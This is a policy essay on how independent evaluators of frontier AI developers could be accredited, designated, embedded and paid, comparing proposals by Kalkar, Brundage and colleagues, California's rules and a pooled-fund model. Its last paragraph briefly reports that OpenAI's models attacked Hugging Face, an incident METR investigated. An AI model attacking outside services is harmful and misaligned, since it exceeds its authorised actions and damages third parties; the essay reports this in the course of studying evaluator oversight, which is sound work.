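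Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, according to a figure that Kalkar and colleagues cite. At that rate, a yearly audit would happen once every six releases, and a six-monthly audit once every three. Of the bills that Kalkar and colleagues compare, only Ohio's lets the state revoke a licence because the assessor's methods have become obsolete.

### The White House Accord

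The federal government also has a voluntary agreement with the companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the developers signed on 29 September 2026. The accord has that name because the administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence" (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

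Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the requirements they will audit against. In that month they can learn how the company works, but they can't yet judge whether its controls are good enough. The emphasis on internal controls makes ISO/IEC 17021-1 the closest standard.

### Accredit now or wait for better methods?

Supporters of early accreditation argue that companies are already releasing powerful models and that outsiders need a way to tell good auditors from bad ones. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier developers, with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would oversee them and could revoke accreditation, while the government would have the final say on its standards. The proposal is based on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of American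 listed companies.

These audits would be broader than what either ISO/IEC 17025 or 17021-1 covers alone. Auditors would verify the developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices, including models it uses only internally, its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions about safety. Brundage and colleagues argue that even a sound test of one model can give a misleading picture of the company, for example if the model is easy to steal. An auditing organisation that lacks some of the necessary skills can bring in other organisations.

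The January 2026 proposal allows for immature audit methods by sorting audits into four levels. Level 1 was the best that auditors did at the time. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 2 requires more confidential information and a wider view of the company, and the proposal recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

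Grading audits by level is less misleading than a single pass mark and lets auditors start work before the hardest problems are solved. But customers may see that a company has passed an accredited audit and not ask at which level.

Some supporters of early accreditation would profit from it. People from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate models, and from AIUC and UL Solutions, which have assurance businesses, contributed to Brundage and colleagues' proposal, though they did not necessarily endorse every claim in it. Certification bodies such as BSI would also profit. These supporters may well be right, but accreditation would help their business whether or not it improved the tests.

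Kalkar and three colleagues propose designating evaluators in stages, beginning with checks of expertise and quality management. All four belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so they have a stake too. Small evaluators could show good quality management with detailed protocols and declarations of interests, without hiring a compliance team. Once researchers had validated methods for a particular question, evaluators would have to use them to keep their designation. Until then, evaluators would have to disclose that no reliable method existed.

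Each designation would cover a defined kind of work, much like a scope of accreditation. An evaluator approved to assess AI tutors in classrooms could not then test hacking skills. The designating body would monitor evaluators by reviewing randomly chosen evaluations, high-stakes ones and those that had drawn credible complaints. It could accept an evaluation, require corrections or declare it seriously deficient. Individual evaluators would also take proficiency tests, some disguised as ordinary work. This oversight would be much stronger than the annual report that California requires.

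The proposal is weaker on how to move from one stage to the next. A designating body with no deadline could keep its first, easy criteria for years, especially if the evaluators who had already qualified preferred them. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest drawing on ISO/IEC 42006 for the designation framework, but that standard would be little help with organisations that test models.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

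A third approach is to give a few trusted evaluators deep access and let formal rules develop later. Kalkar and colleagues recount that Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to bring in independent evaluators with access similar to that of employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes such an arrangement between Anthropic and six people from METR. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

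These evaluators have access that no accreditation certificate would give them, including to internal models, incident records and the staff who work on them. They also have more time to investigate than an outsider with a few days and a standard user account.

But the companies choose the evaluators. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. The main weakness of the arrangement is that Anthropic can decline to renew its evaluators, whereas a regulator sends bank examiners and the bank has no such choice. Anthropic has also helped the consulting firm Accenture set up an evaluation practice. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid evaluators to sell advice to the companies they evaluate, a rule similar to the consultancy ban in ISO/IEC 17021-1.

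Evaluators may also think too much like the people they evaluate. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, warn of a "monoculture" in which evaluators and developers' staff share social circles and similar ideas about which risks matter (quoted in Kalkar and colleagues). A financially independent and technically excellent evaluator could still overlook a problem that nobody in those circles worries about. None of the accreditation standards would reliably detect this, although an accreditation body could ask who outside the field had reviewed the choice of tests.

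A government could combine early accreditation, staged designation and embedded access, for example by requiring embedded evaluators to have a designation. The European Commission plans to discuss a similar idea in January 2027. It asks whether embedded evaluators should have public qualification tiers and whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade them. It also asks how long a developer may delay publication, and how a report should indicate that missing material affects its conclusions. Staged designation best suits the current state of evaluation methods, provided the government sets dates for reviewing each stage. Embedded access can't replace it, because a developer can withdraw access that no law requires.

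### Who would pay?

Designation doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient designated evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another. They propose a compulsory pooled fund, like the central pool in the Gujarat trial.

Under their plan, the law would require developers to pay fees into a fund in advance, based on the amount and complexity of the work. The body that designates evaluators would house the fund, but a separately governed administrator would manage it. For each job, evaluators would submit a plan of what they would test and what access they needed. A committee would reject inadequate plans before comparing the prices of the rest. If several evaluators qualified, it would rotate the work among them or hold a competition. The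 developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but could not choose its own evaluator. The administrator would pay evaluators when they reached agreed milestones, regardless of their findings.

Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block its use. The reserve could serve the same purpose as Gujarat's back-checks. Gujarat's accuracy bonus would be harder to copy, because nobody knows the right score for a model.

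Kalkar and colleagues draw on several existing arrangements, none of which is an exact match:

| Arrangement | Who provides the money | Where it falls short as a model |
|---|---|---|
| PCAOB | Listed companies and brokers, by law | The fees pay for supervising auditors; companies still hire their own |
| US drug-approval fees | Drug companies, by law | The fees support a government regulator, not private evaluators |
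| "Skilled person" reviews by Britain's financial regulator | The firm under review | The regulator may let the firm appoint the reviewer |
| Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about online content | Meta, through a trust that began with $130 million | The board depends on Meta to top up the trust |
| International Accord on safety in clothing factories | Clothing brands, on a sliding scale | Brands join voluntarily |
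| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and vehicle makers | It needs some public money |

A pooled fund would still depend on a few very large companies, which could lobby for lower fees or a more lenient administrator. It would also need enough evaluators to choose from. If only three organisations could test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, and all three hoped to work inside the same laboratories, assigning them at random would achieve little. The plan therefore includes grants for new evaluators and for shared methods.

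California has rejected this approach for now by letting the assessed company pay. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the company, but don't require one before early accreditation begins.

Fees are also only part of the cost. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, METR investigated the incident and used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models. According to the California State Senate, OpenAI provided the access free, and the model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack. METR therefore relied on OpenAI for a tool it used to investigate OpenAI's own models. With a pooled fund, METR could have paid for the access itself or run part of the analysis on another company's model.
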